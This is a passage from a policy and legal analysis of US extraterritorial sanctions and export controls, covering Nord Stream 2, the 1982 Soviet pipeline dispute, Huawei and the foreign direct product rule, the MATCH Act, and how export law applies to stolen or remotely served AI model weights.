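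The delay was less than Congress wanted, but it kept Gazprom dependent on Ukraine's pipelines for longer, and Nord Stream 2 was still waiting for a German permit when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Losing a year and a half could hurt the thief of an AI model much more than it hurt Gazprom, because newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one by then.

### Germany's objections

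Germany was closing its nuclear plants and using less coal, while gas production in Europe was falling. The German government argued that a direct pipeline would make supplies more secure, and that the choice of supplier belonged to Europeans. In June 2017 Foreign Minister Sigmar Gabriel and Austria's chancellor, Christian Kern, said in a joint statement that "Europe's energy supply network is Europe's affair". Heiko Maas, Gabriel's successor, took the same position in 2019. Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, called the December 2019 sanctions a serious interference in Germany's internal affairs.

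German ministers also suspected a commercial motive. The 2017 sanctions law said the United States should prioritise its energy exports in order to create American jobs, and American companies were selling liquefied natural gas in Europe. Maas said Germany would welcome more American gas if the price was right.

In August 2020, Cruz and two other Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Ron Johnson, wrote to the company that ran the port of Sassnitz, on the German island of Rügen. They threatened it with crushing sanctions if it kept storing pipes for the project and serving the Russian ships. The town of Sassnitz owned most of the company, so the letter in effect threatened a German municipality over work that German law allowed. The senators could not impose sanctions themselves, but the company had to consider that the administration might.

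The German state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania created a foundation that could act as a middleman and protect companies from sanctions, according to *Nord Stream 2* (Pifer, 2021). The state may have chosen a foundation because PEESA exempted non-business entities of EU member states.

EU institutions opposed both the pipeline and the sanctions. The European Commission considered Nord Stream 2 unnecessary for Europe's energy security, and in January 2021 the European Parliament voted overwhelmingly to demand a halt to construction. But the Commission said that the EU did not recognise the extraterritorial application of US sanctions, which it considered contrary to international law (quoted in Malherbe, 2021, *U.S. Economic Sanctions Against Nord Stream 2 Under International Jurisdiction Principles*).

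The legal objection was weaker than German ministers suggested. Sinha and Talmon consider the visa bans and asset freezes lawful, and Ruys and Ryngaert similarly accept most access restrictions. Malherbe agrees that the bans and freezes are lawful but finds hardly any legal basis for fining or imprisoning foreigners under the act. Allseas stopped work because it feared exclusion rather than a fine.

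### The Ukrainian, Polish and American case

Before the first Nord Stream pipeline opened in 2011, about 80% of Russia's gas exports to Europe crossed Ukraine. By 2019 the share was about 45%. Ukraine earned $2.1 billion from this transit in 2020 and expected to lose most of that income if Nord Stream 2 opened. The transit gas also helped Ukraine's gas network run efficiently, and the same pipes supplied Ukrainian homes and factories.

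Ukraine's greater fear was that Russia would attack. Many Ukrainians believed that Russia held back because it needed their pipelines. When Gazprom cut off Ukraine in the winters of 2006 and 2009, customers farther west lost their gas too. With enough pipes under the Baltic, Russia could close the Ukrainian route and keep selling to Germany.

Poland made a similar argument about itself and its neighbours. In 2016 it bought 74% of its imported gas from Gazprom, some of which came through a pipeline that also served Germany. If Germany no longer needed that route, Russia could threaten Poland with less harm to itself. The Polish government was already paying for alternatives, including a terminal for liquefied gas and a pipeline from Norway. Poland and Lithuania also accepted higher prices for American gas to reduce their dependence on Russia.

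The US government adopted much of this reasoning. The State Department called Nord Stream 2 a tool of Russian aggression against Ukraine and said it would help keep Europe reliant on Russian gas. The argument about reliance was weaker because, as Pifer observed, Germany could import similar amounts of Russian gas through existing pipelines if the new one never opened.

Russia's invasion showed that Ukraine and Poland had judged its intentions better than Germany had. It also cast doubt on the idea that gas transit through Ukraine restrained Russia, since Russia attacked while Nord Stream 2 was idle and Russian gas was still crossing Ukraine.

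### The waiver and the German decision

By May 2021 the Biden administration could either sanction the pipeline's owner and risk a rupture with Germany, or let the Russian ships finish the pipeline. On May 19 the State Department told Congress that Nord Stream 2 AG and its chief executive, Matthias Warnig, qualified for sanctions, but it waived the sanctions (Łoskot-Strachota 2021, *Nord Stream 2 AG exempted from US sanctions*). US officials doubted that more sanctions would keep the pipeline from opening, and they wanted German cooperation against Russia on other matters. Many members of Congress urged the administration to end the waiver.

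In July 2021 the United States and Germany issued a joint statement. Germany promised to act against Russia, possibly with sanctions, if Russia used energy as a weapon or committed further aggression against Ukraine. It also promised to invest in Ukrainian energy projects and to press Russia to extend its gas transit contract with Ukraine beyond 2024. The Polish and Ukrainian foreign ministers said the decision to stop opposing the pipeline had created "a political, military, and energy threat" (quoted in Congressional Research Service 2021). Critics doubted that Germany would keep its promises.

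Germany kept its most important commitment. On February 22, 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion, Scholz, by then chancellor, ordered his economics ministry to withdraw its opinion that Nord Stream 2 posed no threat to supply security. The German regulator could not certify the pipeline without that opinion, and the pipeline could not carry gas until it was certified. On February 23, Biden ended the waiver and sanctioned Nord Stream 2 AG. Explosions in September 2022 wrecked one of the pipeline's two pipes, and the other has remained idle.

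Germany, a US ally, stopped the pipeline after US sanctions had failed to. The delay the sanctions caused may have made Scholz's decision easier. If Allseas had finished in early 2020 and certification had taken about a year, Germany would probably have been receiving gas through Nord Stream 2 by the time of the invasion. Shutting off gas that customers were already using would have been much harder.

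### The Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States had clashed with its allies over a Russian gas pipeline once before. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying a Soviet pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The ban stopped General Electric from shipping rotors, the spinning core of the turbines that drive gas along a pipeline. European companies were building those turbines under licence from the company.

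On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign licensees of American technology, even if they had already signed contracts. The Commerce Department estimated that this affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries (Perlow 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*). One of them, West Germany's AEG-Kanis, had a 47-turbine contract that supported more than 1,000 jobs.

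European governments both protested the US restrictions and acted against them. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. On August 26 French police supervised the loading of the compressors onto a ship, and the same day the Commerce Department cut the company off from American exports. Britain invoked a law that let ministers forbid companies to obey foreign trade restrictions. The European Community (1982) protested that using American designs did not put a European company under US jurisdiction.

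A court in The Hague reached a similar result in September. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with American owners, had refused to deliver seismic equipment that a French buyer had ordered for the Soviet Union. *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), the law report, shows that the court had to decide whether nationality, national security or effects inside the United States could justify applying the American ban abroad. It found that none of them did and ordered Sensor to deliver.

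Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13 and announced that the allies had substantially agreed to limit credit to the Soviet Union. Three hours later, France said it was not a party to any such agreement. In June, American officials had predicted that the ban would delay the pipeline by one to three years, according to press reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982). The pipeline opened in 1984, the year the Soviet Union had planned.

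Companies delivered in 1982 partly because their own governments ordered them to. Allseas received no such order in 2019. Germany had no authority to make a Swiss-based company lay pipe, and the EU had not added PEESA to its blocking statute. The form of the American measure also mattered, because a European court could reject Reagan's claim that he had the right to forbid exports from Europe but could not restore the access to the United States that PEESA threatened to withhold.

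Reagan also applied a double standard. He had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union, yet he asked Europeans to give up their contracts. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, argues that this reluctance to bear the costs undermined American credibility.

In both disputes, Moscow looked for ways to replace what it could no longer buy, as it had after an earlier embargo. In 1962 the United States persuaded West Germany to cancel sales of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. The Soviet Union learned to make the pipe itself and finished the pipeline slightly late. Perlow recounts that a year or two later, the Soviet ambassador thanked an American official for forcing his country to build pipe factories.

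## Huawei, the foreign direct product rule and the chip factories of allies

On May 15, 2020, BIS extended American export law to chips that the Taiwanese company TSMC made for Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, took no new orders from Huawei after that day. BIS based its claim of jurisdiction mainly on the American machines in TSMC's factories. Reagan had made a similar claim in 1982 about turbines built to American designs. Manufacturers' own governments ordered them to deliver those turbines anyway, but Taiwan's government gave TSMC no such order.

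### The parts of the rule

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, when the United States wanted to stop the Soviet bloc from getting goods that foreign factories had made with American technology. For decades it mainly covered goods controlled for national security reasons, and it later expanded to military and satellite parts.

Each version of the rule has a product scope, which concerns what the item is and how it was made. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* describes two ways for a foreign item to fall within that scope. It can be the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or it can come from a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology. A plant meets this test if even one "major component" of it is such a direct product. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single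 machine can bring everything made on a production line under the rule.

Most versions also have a second test, which depends on where the item is going, who will receive it or what they will use it for. BIS's version for satellite parts, for example, applies only to certain destinations, including the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. A satellite part made in a Korean plant built with controlled American spacecraft technology is subject to the EAR if it is going to China but not, under this version, if it is going to France.

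An item that meets both tests is subject to the EAR, but whether its seller needs a licence is a separate question.

### Why the 2019 listing did not stop TSMC

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, including HiSilicon, which designed the processors for Huawei's phones. American suppliers now needed licences, and Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones. TSMC announced that it would keep supplying Huawei.

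TSMC could still supply Huawei with HiSilicon processors made in Taiwan because the Entity List restricts only items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and these processors were not. They were not of US origin. The de minimis rule counts only American content in the finished product, so the American machines used to make the chips did not count. The foreign direct product rule did not cover them either, because in 2019 its main version applied only if both the American technology and the finished product were controlled for national security, and an ordinary phone processor was not.

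### The two changes in 2020

In May 2020 BIS wrote a version of the FDPR for Huawei alone. It covered chips that a foreign manufacturer made to a design by Huawei or a listed affiliate, if the manufacturer used certain American equipment and knew the chips were going to Huawei. The list of American technology behind that equipment was much longer than in the old rule and included items that BIS had barely controlled before.

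This left a gap for chips that Huawei did not design. Huawei could, for instance, buy finished phone processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that also used TSMC's factories. In August BIS dropped the design requirement. The rule now applied whenever Huawei was a party to the sale, or when the seller knew the item would go into something Huawei made or ordered.

| | Main version in 2019 | May 2020 | August 2020 |
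|---|---|---|---|
| American input | Technology controlled for national security | Listed chip, computing and telecoms technology, or equipment based on it | Same |
| Foreign product | Controlled for national security | Made by Huawei or to its design | Any |
| Destination or buyer | Certain countries, including China | Huawei | Huawei as a party to the sale, or as maker or buyer of the final product |
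| HiSilicon processor made by TSMC | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| MediaTek processor sold to Huawei | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The May rule let factories finish chips already in production and ship them by September 14. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in July that the company did not plan to ship to Huawei after that date. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory chipmakers, reportedly stopped selling to Huawei in September too.

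Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, a far larger share than a typical European bank earned from Iran. But customers in North America provided about 60%, and TSMC's plants could not run for long without American machines, spare parts and engineers. In the terms used for the banks, *V* was large but *L* was close to the whole company. TSMC also replaced the lost orders quickly, and its revenue grew by about 31% in dollars in 2020, because other customers wanted the same production lines.

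### The effect on Huawei

Huawei was the world's largest phone maker in the second quarter of 2020, more than a year after the United States added it to the Entity List. It had stockpiled chips before the September deadline, so most of the damage came later. Revenue from its consumer business, which sells the phones, fell from 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021. Total revenue fell by 29%, to 637 billion yuan.

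Part of this decline came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Honor had shipped more than 70 million phones a year, over a quarter of the group's shipments but a smaller share of its phone revenue. The sale was also a result of the rule, because Huawei sold Honor so that the brand could buy chips again. The loss of Google's apps had also hurt Huawei's sales outside China since 2019. But the timing suggests that the chip cutoff did most of the harm, because total phone shipments were still growing in 2019, when new models had already lost Google's apps.

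BIS granted some licences. In November 2020 it allowed Qualcomm, an American chip designer, to sell phone chips to Huawei for 4G networks, but not for the newer 5G ones. For several years Huawei's new phones therefore ran on slower networks than its competitors' phones did.

### The Seagate penalty

Seagate, a hard disk drive maker run from California, decided that the August 2020 rule did not cover its drives and kept selling to Huawei. Its two main competitors stopped, which left Seagate as Huawei's only supplier of hard drives. Between August 2020 and September 2021 it sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion. Its factories, mostly in Asia, used controlled American equipment, including machines that inspected the surfaces of the disks.

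In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, then the largest standalone penalty BIS had imposed. BIS estimated that this was more than twice the profit on the sales. Seagate could pay in instalments over five years, and BIS suspended a denial order that it could revive if the company broke the terms. But prosecutors had taken the full face value of the payments from BNP Paribas, an approach that would have cost Seagate $1.1 billion.

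Seagate was also easy to punish because it had American managers, offices and customers. The case is good evidence that BIS will enforce the FDPR against a company that misreads "major component", but weaker evidence of what BIS could do to a foreign factory that needs little from the United States.

### Huawei's domestic chips

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new HiSilicon processor. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List since December 2020, had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process. TSMC had introduced that generation in 2018 and was by then making 3-nanometre chips for Apple. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, close to its 2020 peak.

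The rule kept Huawei from launching its own advanced phone processor for almost three years, and the one it then launched used an older generation of technology. The rule also gave SMIC a large customer that had no other supplier for these chips. The Soviet Union had built its own pipe factories after the 1962 embargo, but it did not need foreign machines made in only one country. SMIC, however, made its 7-nanometre chips on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon.

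Huawei also seems to have kept getting some chips from TSMC. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made part in one of Huawei's Ascend processors, which run AI models. TSMC had reportedly made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. A factory deceived by a false customer does not "know" that Huawei is the buyer, unless it has missed obvious warning signs. BIS responded in January 2025 by presuming that many advanced chips need a licence unless the factory can show otherwise. Its November 2026 rule narrowed the ways factories can rebut this presumption when an unapproved company designed the chip, as Morrison Foerster explained.

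### Versions for Russia and for China's chip industry

BIS reused the Huawei design within two years. It announced two versions against Russia and Belarus on February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. One covered certain goods going to either country, and the other a much wider range going to their militaries. That October, BIS applied the Entity List version to Chinese organisations it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts.

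The October 2022 controls also included one version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips above a performance threshold and another for supercomputers in China. A Shanghai start-up could no longer design a powerful AI chip and have TSMC make it without a licence. BIS later widened the chip version to cover destinations worldwide and kept that coverage in November 2026. In January 2025 it wrote another version for model weights.

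In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* created one version of the foreign direct product rule for specified chipmaking equipment, mainly when it goes to China, and another for supplies to certain listed Chinese plants. A machine can fall under these rules because it contains a chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does.

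### The exemptions for allies

The Russia rules did not apply to exports from 32 countries that had adopted, or promised, similar controls of their own. A German exporter had to get a licence from the German government, and BIS saw no need for a second one from the United States. The exemptions avoided a dispute over jurisdiction and spared BIS work that allied officials could do better. They also rewarded countries for joining. The first list left out South Korea, which worried Korean manufacturers that sold in Russia. The South Korean government announced its own controls within days, and the United States exempted the country in early March.

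The December 2024 rules exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, the two main foreign makers of advanced chipmaking equipment. They did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

The Netherlands had already done much of what Washington wanted. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to China. In 2023 the Dutch government also began to require licences for some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the kind SMIC uses. That October BIS claimed jurisdiction over two more DUV models if they contained any American parts. The Netherlands took over the licensing of both models in September 2024. The Dutch government accepted limits on sales to China but wanted to set them itself.

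Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its rule does not name China, and the government said it was not aimed at any one country. Japan had reason to be careful, because Chinese officials reportedly warned that its carmakers could lose access to critical minerals if it imposed further restrictions.

South Korea has more to lose inside China, where Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips. It did not match the American controls. After the December 2024 rules, its trade ministry said it expected only a limited effect on Korean companies. The two chipmakers still need American permission to bring new tools to their Chinese factories. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced their open-ended permission with yearly approvals.

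Each of these governments also has to consider what the others will do. If Japan stops selling a machine to China and the Netherlands does not, Japan loses the sale and China still gets its factory. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that no country wants to be the first to give up so large a market.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon put a time limit on the exemptions for chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American officials usually adopted stricter controls first and gave the Dutch and Japanese time to follow. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, introduced in the House in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to follow.

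Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, US officials would have to list the equipment and the chip plants it covers. They would also have to press the allies that make such equipment to ban its sale to China and to stop servicing machines in the listed plants. At day 150, they would tell Congress which allies had not done so, and then issue rules that put those countries' exports under US jurisdiction. They could delay this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. An ally that later adopted matching controls could have the American ones lifted. The act would expire after five years.

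The bill would require BIS to act where it now has discretion. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) says BIS would do so through the FDPR. The bill would also cover foreign goods sent to the listed plants if they contain any amount of American content.

Lithography machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts, so a ban on servicing could gradually shut down the machines a factory already has, which a ban on new sales would leave in place. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limits on sales would make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying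 so, but SMIC's progress since 2020 gives the argument some support.

In November, the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Members of the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, expressed serious concerns. Both remarks appear in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and the Chinese Communist Party, which owns the newspaper, has an interest in publicizing allied anger at Washington. By December 5, Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress.

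Appealing to Congress makes sense for the Dutch, because they could not count on ASML to defy the law once it passed. ASML builds the light sources for its machines in California and sells to American chipmakers, so it would probably comply as quickly as TSMC did.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of the bill by July, according to Senator Banks's office. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it. But on December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, negotiators had softened the servicing ban so that ASML would need American permission for restricted work but could still get it. Congress had not voted on the final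 text by December 5.

### Huawei's AI chips and General Prohibition 10

A data center could try to avoid all of these rules by running on Chinese chips. On May 13, 2025, BIS tried to close off that option for Huawei's Ascend processors by announcing in a press release that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced that statement with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

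The guidance used General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing with an item known to have been involved in a violation. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or a factory had probably made them with American machines. The FDPR would then put the chips under the EAR, and producing or selling them would have needed a licence that nobody had obtained. A company in Kuala Lumpur that ran the chips in its data centre could therefore break American law, even if it had bought them from a Chinese dealer and paid in ringgit. BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and said it would not pursue anyone who obtained such a chip only to test or analyse it.

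The softer wording kept the same legal theory, so it changed less than it seemed to. The first version stated the violation as a fact, while the second left BIS to prove in each case how the chip was made and what the user knew. After such a public warning, a large cloud company would find it hard to claim it did not know.

China's Ministry of Commerce said the revised wording was still discriminatory and accused the United States of undermining a trade truce the two countries had reached in Geneva the day before the guidance. On May 21 it warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measure could violate the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational with data centers in both Shanghai and Singapore could thus face American penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them.

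That same week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 Huawei AI servers, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The office gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the guidance was the cause. Malaysia did have good reason to avoid a dispute with the United States, because it wanted to keep buying American AI chips.

If the host of a stolen model could get all its chips from Huawei, the guidance's threat to cut it off from American chips would have little force.

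### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the companies it names, so a listed company in Shenzhen could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically restricted any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. According to the November 2025 notice suspending the rule, BIS would add the listed owners' shares together. If two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of a Malaysian hosting company, their combined 55% would mean that a supplier needed a licence to sell it a server subject to the EAR. OFAC already treats companies owned by blocked persons in much the same way.

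The rule quickly caused trouble for an ally, the Netherlands. Nexperia, a chipmaker based there, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. On September 30, 2025, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, citing serious problems with how it was run. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips.

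BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year on November 10, 2025. The suspension was part of a deal between Trump and Xi Jinping in which China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Factories worldwide need these metals for magnets and electronics, and China supplies most of them.

In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. China extended several of its own suspensions by two months the same day, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return on January 11.

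## Export controls on model weights, and why remote use escapes them

BIS has kept widening its rules on AI chips since 2022, but it never enforced its control on model weights, which it introduced in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Rule and removed on November 19, 2026. Whether sending a stolen American model abroad breaks export law now depends mostly on who receives it and where. Letting foreigners use the model over the internet usually breaks no export rule.

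### Classification 4E091

BIS keeps a catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology called the Commerce Control List. BIS's 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, added entry 4E091 to the list, covering the weights of AI models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication.

The entry came with a method for counting training operations. In a simple model, each piece of training data takes six operations per weight, two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion pieces of text would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task, counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

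BIS used training compute as a rough measure of what a model could do and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control smaller models because copies were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

The control applied only to closed models, whose developers have not published the weights. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. A company could also build on an open model without falling under the control, as long as the added training did not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

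BIS also excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert them. A strong open model from a Chinese laboratory could therefore have exempted weaker American models from the control.

For all other closed models above the threshold, exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and presume denial for the rest of the world. An exception let companies based in the United States or those 18 places store weights in most other countries, but only in facilities that met BIS's security requirements. BIS was this strict because anyone can copy weights with an ordinary computer. A terrorist group that obtained them once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

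A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that companies trained outside the United States. It treated a data center as a factory for weights and the chips inside as its "major components". If the chips were advanced and subject to the EAR, the weights they produced were also subject to the EAR, anywhere in the world. A French company that trained a large closed model in Norway on such chips would have needed an American license to give the weights to a partner in India, and BIS would have presumed against granting it.

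BIS anticipated distillation in a technical note. Under the note, if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

Suppose a company spent 10²⁴ operations training a small model, half of them on private answers from a closed American model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The small model's official total would have included the American model's training operations, so it would have exceeded 2 × 10²⁶ and 4E091 would have covered the small model. If the company had trained it abroad, the US would still have needed jurisdiction through the chips.

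### Repeal of the control

Exporters were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

Entry 4E091 nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the instruction not to enforce was such a rule, but that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review. The finding did not revive the control. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, says the Diffusion Rule "has never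 been enforced".

That November rule also deleted entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster noted. The foreign direct product rule for weights had covered only items in that entry, so it no longer applied to anything.

Even with full enforcement, 4E091 would have missed many of the models a thief would want. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's claim covered only "most" of them. The technical note on generated data might also have raised the official count for some of the others.

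BIS had expected the most worrying capabilities to appear in models above the threshold. Since models below it can advance the state of the art, a new control would need a lower threshold or, better, a test of what the model can do.

### What export law covers now

Export law can still apply to model weights after the removal of 4E091. American software and technology are generally subject to the EAR, with exceptions such as published information, and sending them abroad electronically is an export. Items that match no entry on the Commerce Control List fall into a residual category called EAR99. Most ordinary goods are EAR99, and a company can send them to most foreign customers without a licence.

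Stolen weights are probably EAR99 as well, but this is an inference, because the repeal removed the entry that named them. A defendant could argue that the EAR don't cover weights because a long series of learned numbers is neither software nor technology. BIS could answer that in 2025 it described AI models as software programs and put their weights in the technology part of its control list. That answer is reasonable, although BIS has since abolished the classification it would rely on.

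EAR99 items need a licence for some destinations, customers and uses. Almost any export to North Korea needs one. A transfer to a company on the Entity List also needs one if the company's listing covers all items subject to the EAR, as many listings do. BIS also restricts any EAR99 item that the exporter knows will help make weapons of mass destruction.

BIS's general military end-use rule for China covers only certain listed items, which would leave out EAR99 weights, but a separate rule on military intelligence covers everything subject to the EAR. A thief would therefore break export law by copying a model for a Chinese signals intelligence unit, but might not by copying it for an unlisted supplier of army trucks.

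These distinctions determine whether General Prohibition 10 can apply to the host, because the host must know of an export violation, and theft alone is not one. A hosting company in Penang might learn from a newspaper that its customer, a Malaysian start-up, copied its model from a laboratory in California. The company would then know of a serious crime, but if nobody needed a licence to send the weights to that start-up, it would not know of an EAR violation, and the prohibition probably would not apply.

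The table below assumes that the weights are EAR99, that the theft happened after the repeal, and that the host knows all the facts.

| Where the weights go | Licence needed | General Prohibition 10 reaches the host |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted private company in Malaysia | Probably not | Probably not |
| Entity List company renting servers in Malaysia | Yes, if its listing covers all items subject to the EAR | Yes |
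| North Korean state hackers renting servers in Malaysia | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Chinese military intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Public website | Probably not, once anyone can download them | Probably not |

Under 4E091, the Malaysian start-up would also have needed a licence if the model was above the threshold. The repeal therefore affected hosts more than thieves, whom prosecutors can still charge with stealing trade secrets.

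BIS could add the start-up to the Entity List after the theft. Anyone who later sent it a new copy of the weights would then need a licence, but the copy already on its server would have arrived lawfully under export law. The listing would be more useful for stopping the start-up from buying servers.

Between May 15, 2025, and November 18, 2026, the regulations required a licence for weights in 4E091, and repealing a rule does not ordinarily erase earlier violations of it. If weights were stolen in that period, BIS could try to use the violation against a host that still stored them. The host would reply that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the rule, and a judge might well find that persuasive.

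Changing the model may also take it outside the EAR. If a thief fine-tunes stolen weights in Malaysia, the result may count as a new, foreign-made item. Under the de minimis rule, American content then counts only if it is controlled for the destination, and EAR99 content is not controlled for most destinations. BIS could object that light fine-tuning leaves the product essentially American. The 2025 rule had covered foreign-made weights in 4E091 even after further training, but nothing in the EAR now settles how much retraining turns an American model into a foreign one.

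If a thief posted stolen weights on an open website, the EAR would probably no longer cover them. Software and technology generally fall outside the EAR once the public can obtain them and pass them on freely, and the usual test is availability, not the owner's consent. Later users could therefore argue that they had downloaded a published model. BIS might respond that a thief should not be able to cancel a legal control by committing another wrong. That would be fairer to the developer, but BIS would have to pursue everyone who downloaded a file that was already widely available online. Controlling published weights would also conflict with BIS's 2025 decision not to control open models.

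### How remote use avoids the rules

With remote inference, the customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. BIS has long held that using a program remotely does not export it.

The first ruling came in January 2009, after a company asked whether selling computing power over the internet was subject to the EAR. BIS (2009) said it was not, because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The answer would change if the provider also sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions. If a customer exported its own data or results, the provider would not normally be the exporter. The provider also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

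BIS attached two limits. Americans may not provide a service that they know will directly help with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or with missiles in certain countries, even if the service involves no export. OFAC may also require a licence for services to some countries or people. The weapons restrictions would apply to an American engineer at a Malaysian data center but not to a Malaysian colleague.

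In January 2011 BIS issued a second opinion, on cloud computing and deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) cautioned that the opinions covered only a limited range of situations and placed the burden of compliance on the customer, not the provider. For example, an engineering company that stored controlled blueprints in the cloud would have to track where they went.

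The third opinion, from November 2014, is the closest to remote inference. Someone had asked BIS about online stores where customers use all of a program's features on the seller's servers and never download it. BIS reaffirmed its earlier position. The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought this completed the guidance on how companies could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarises the conditions. The foreign user must not be able to download the program, and must not receive any of its code, a software licence key or controlled technology.

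An AI model on a server seems to meet these conditions, but the opinions address somewhat different facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company that asked then could not see what its customers were running, whereas a company that sells access to a model knows which model it is. The 2009 and 2014 questions also concerned ordinary commercial services, not stolen software.

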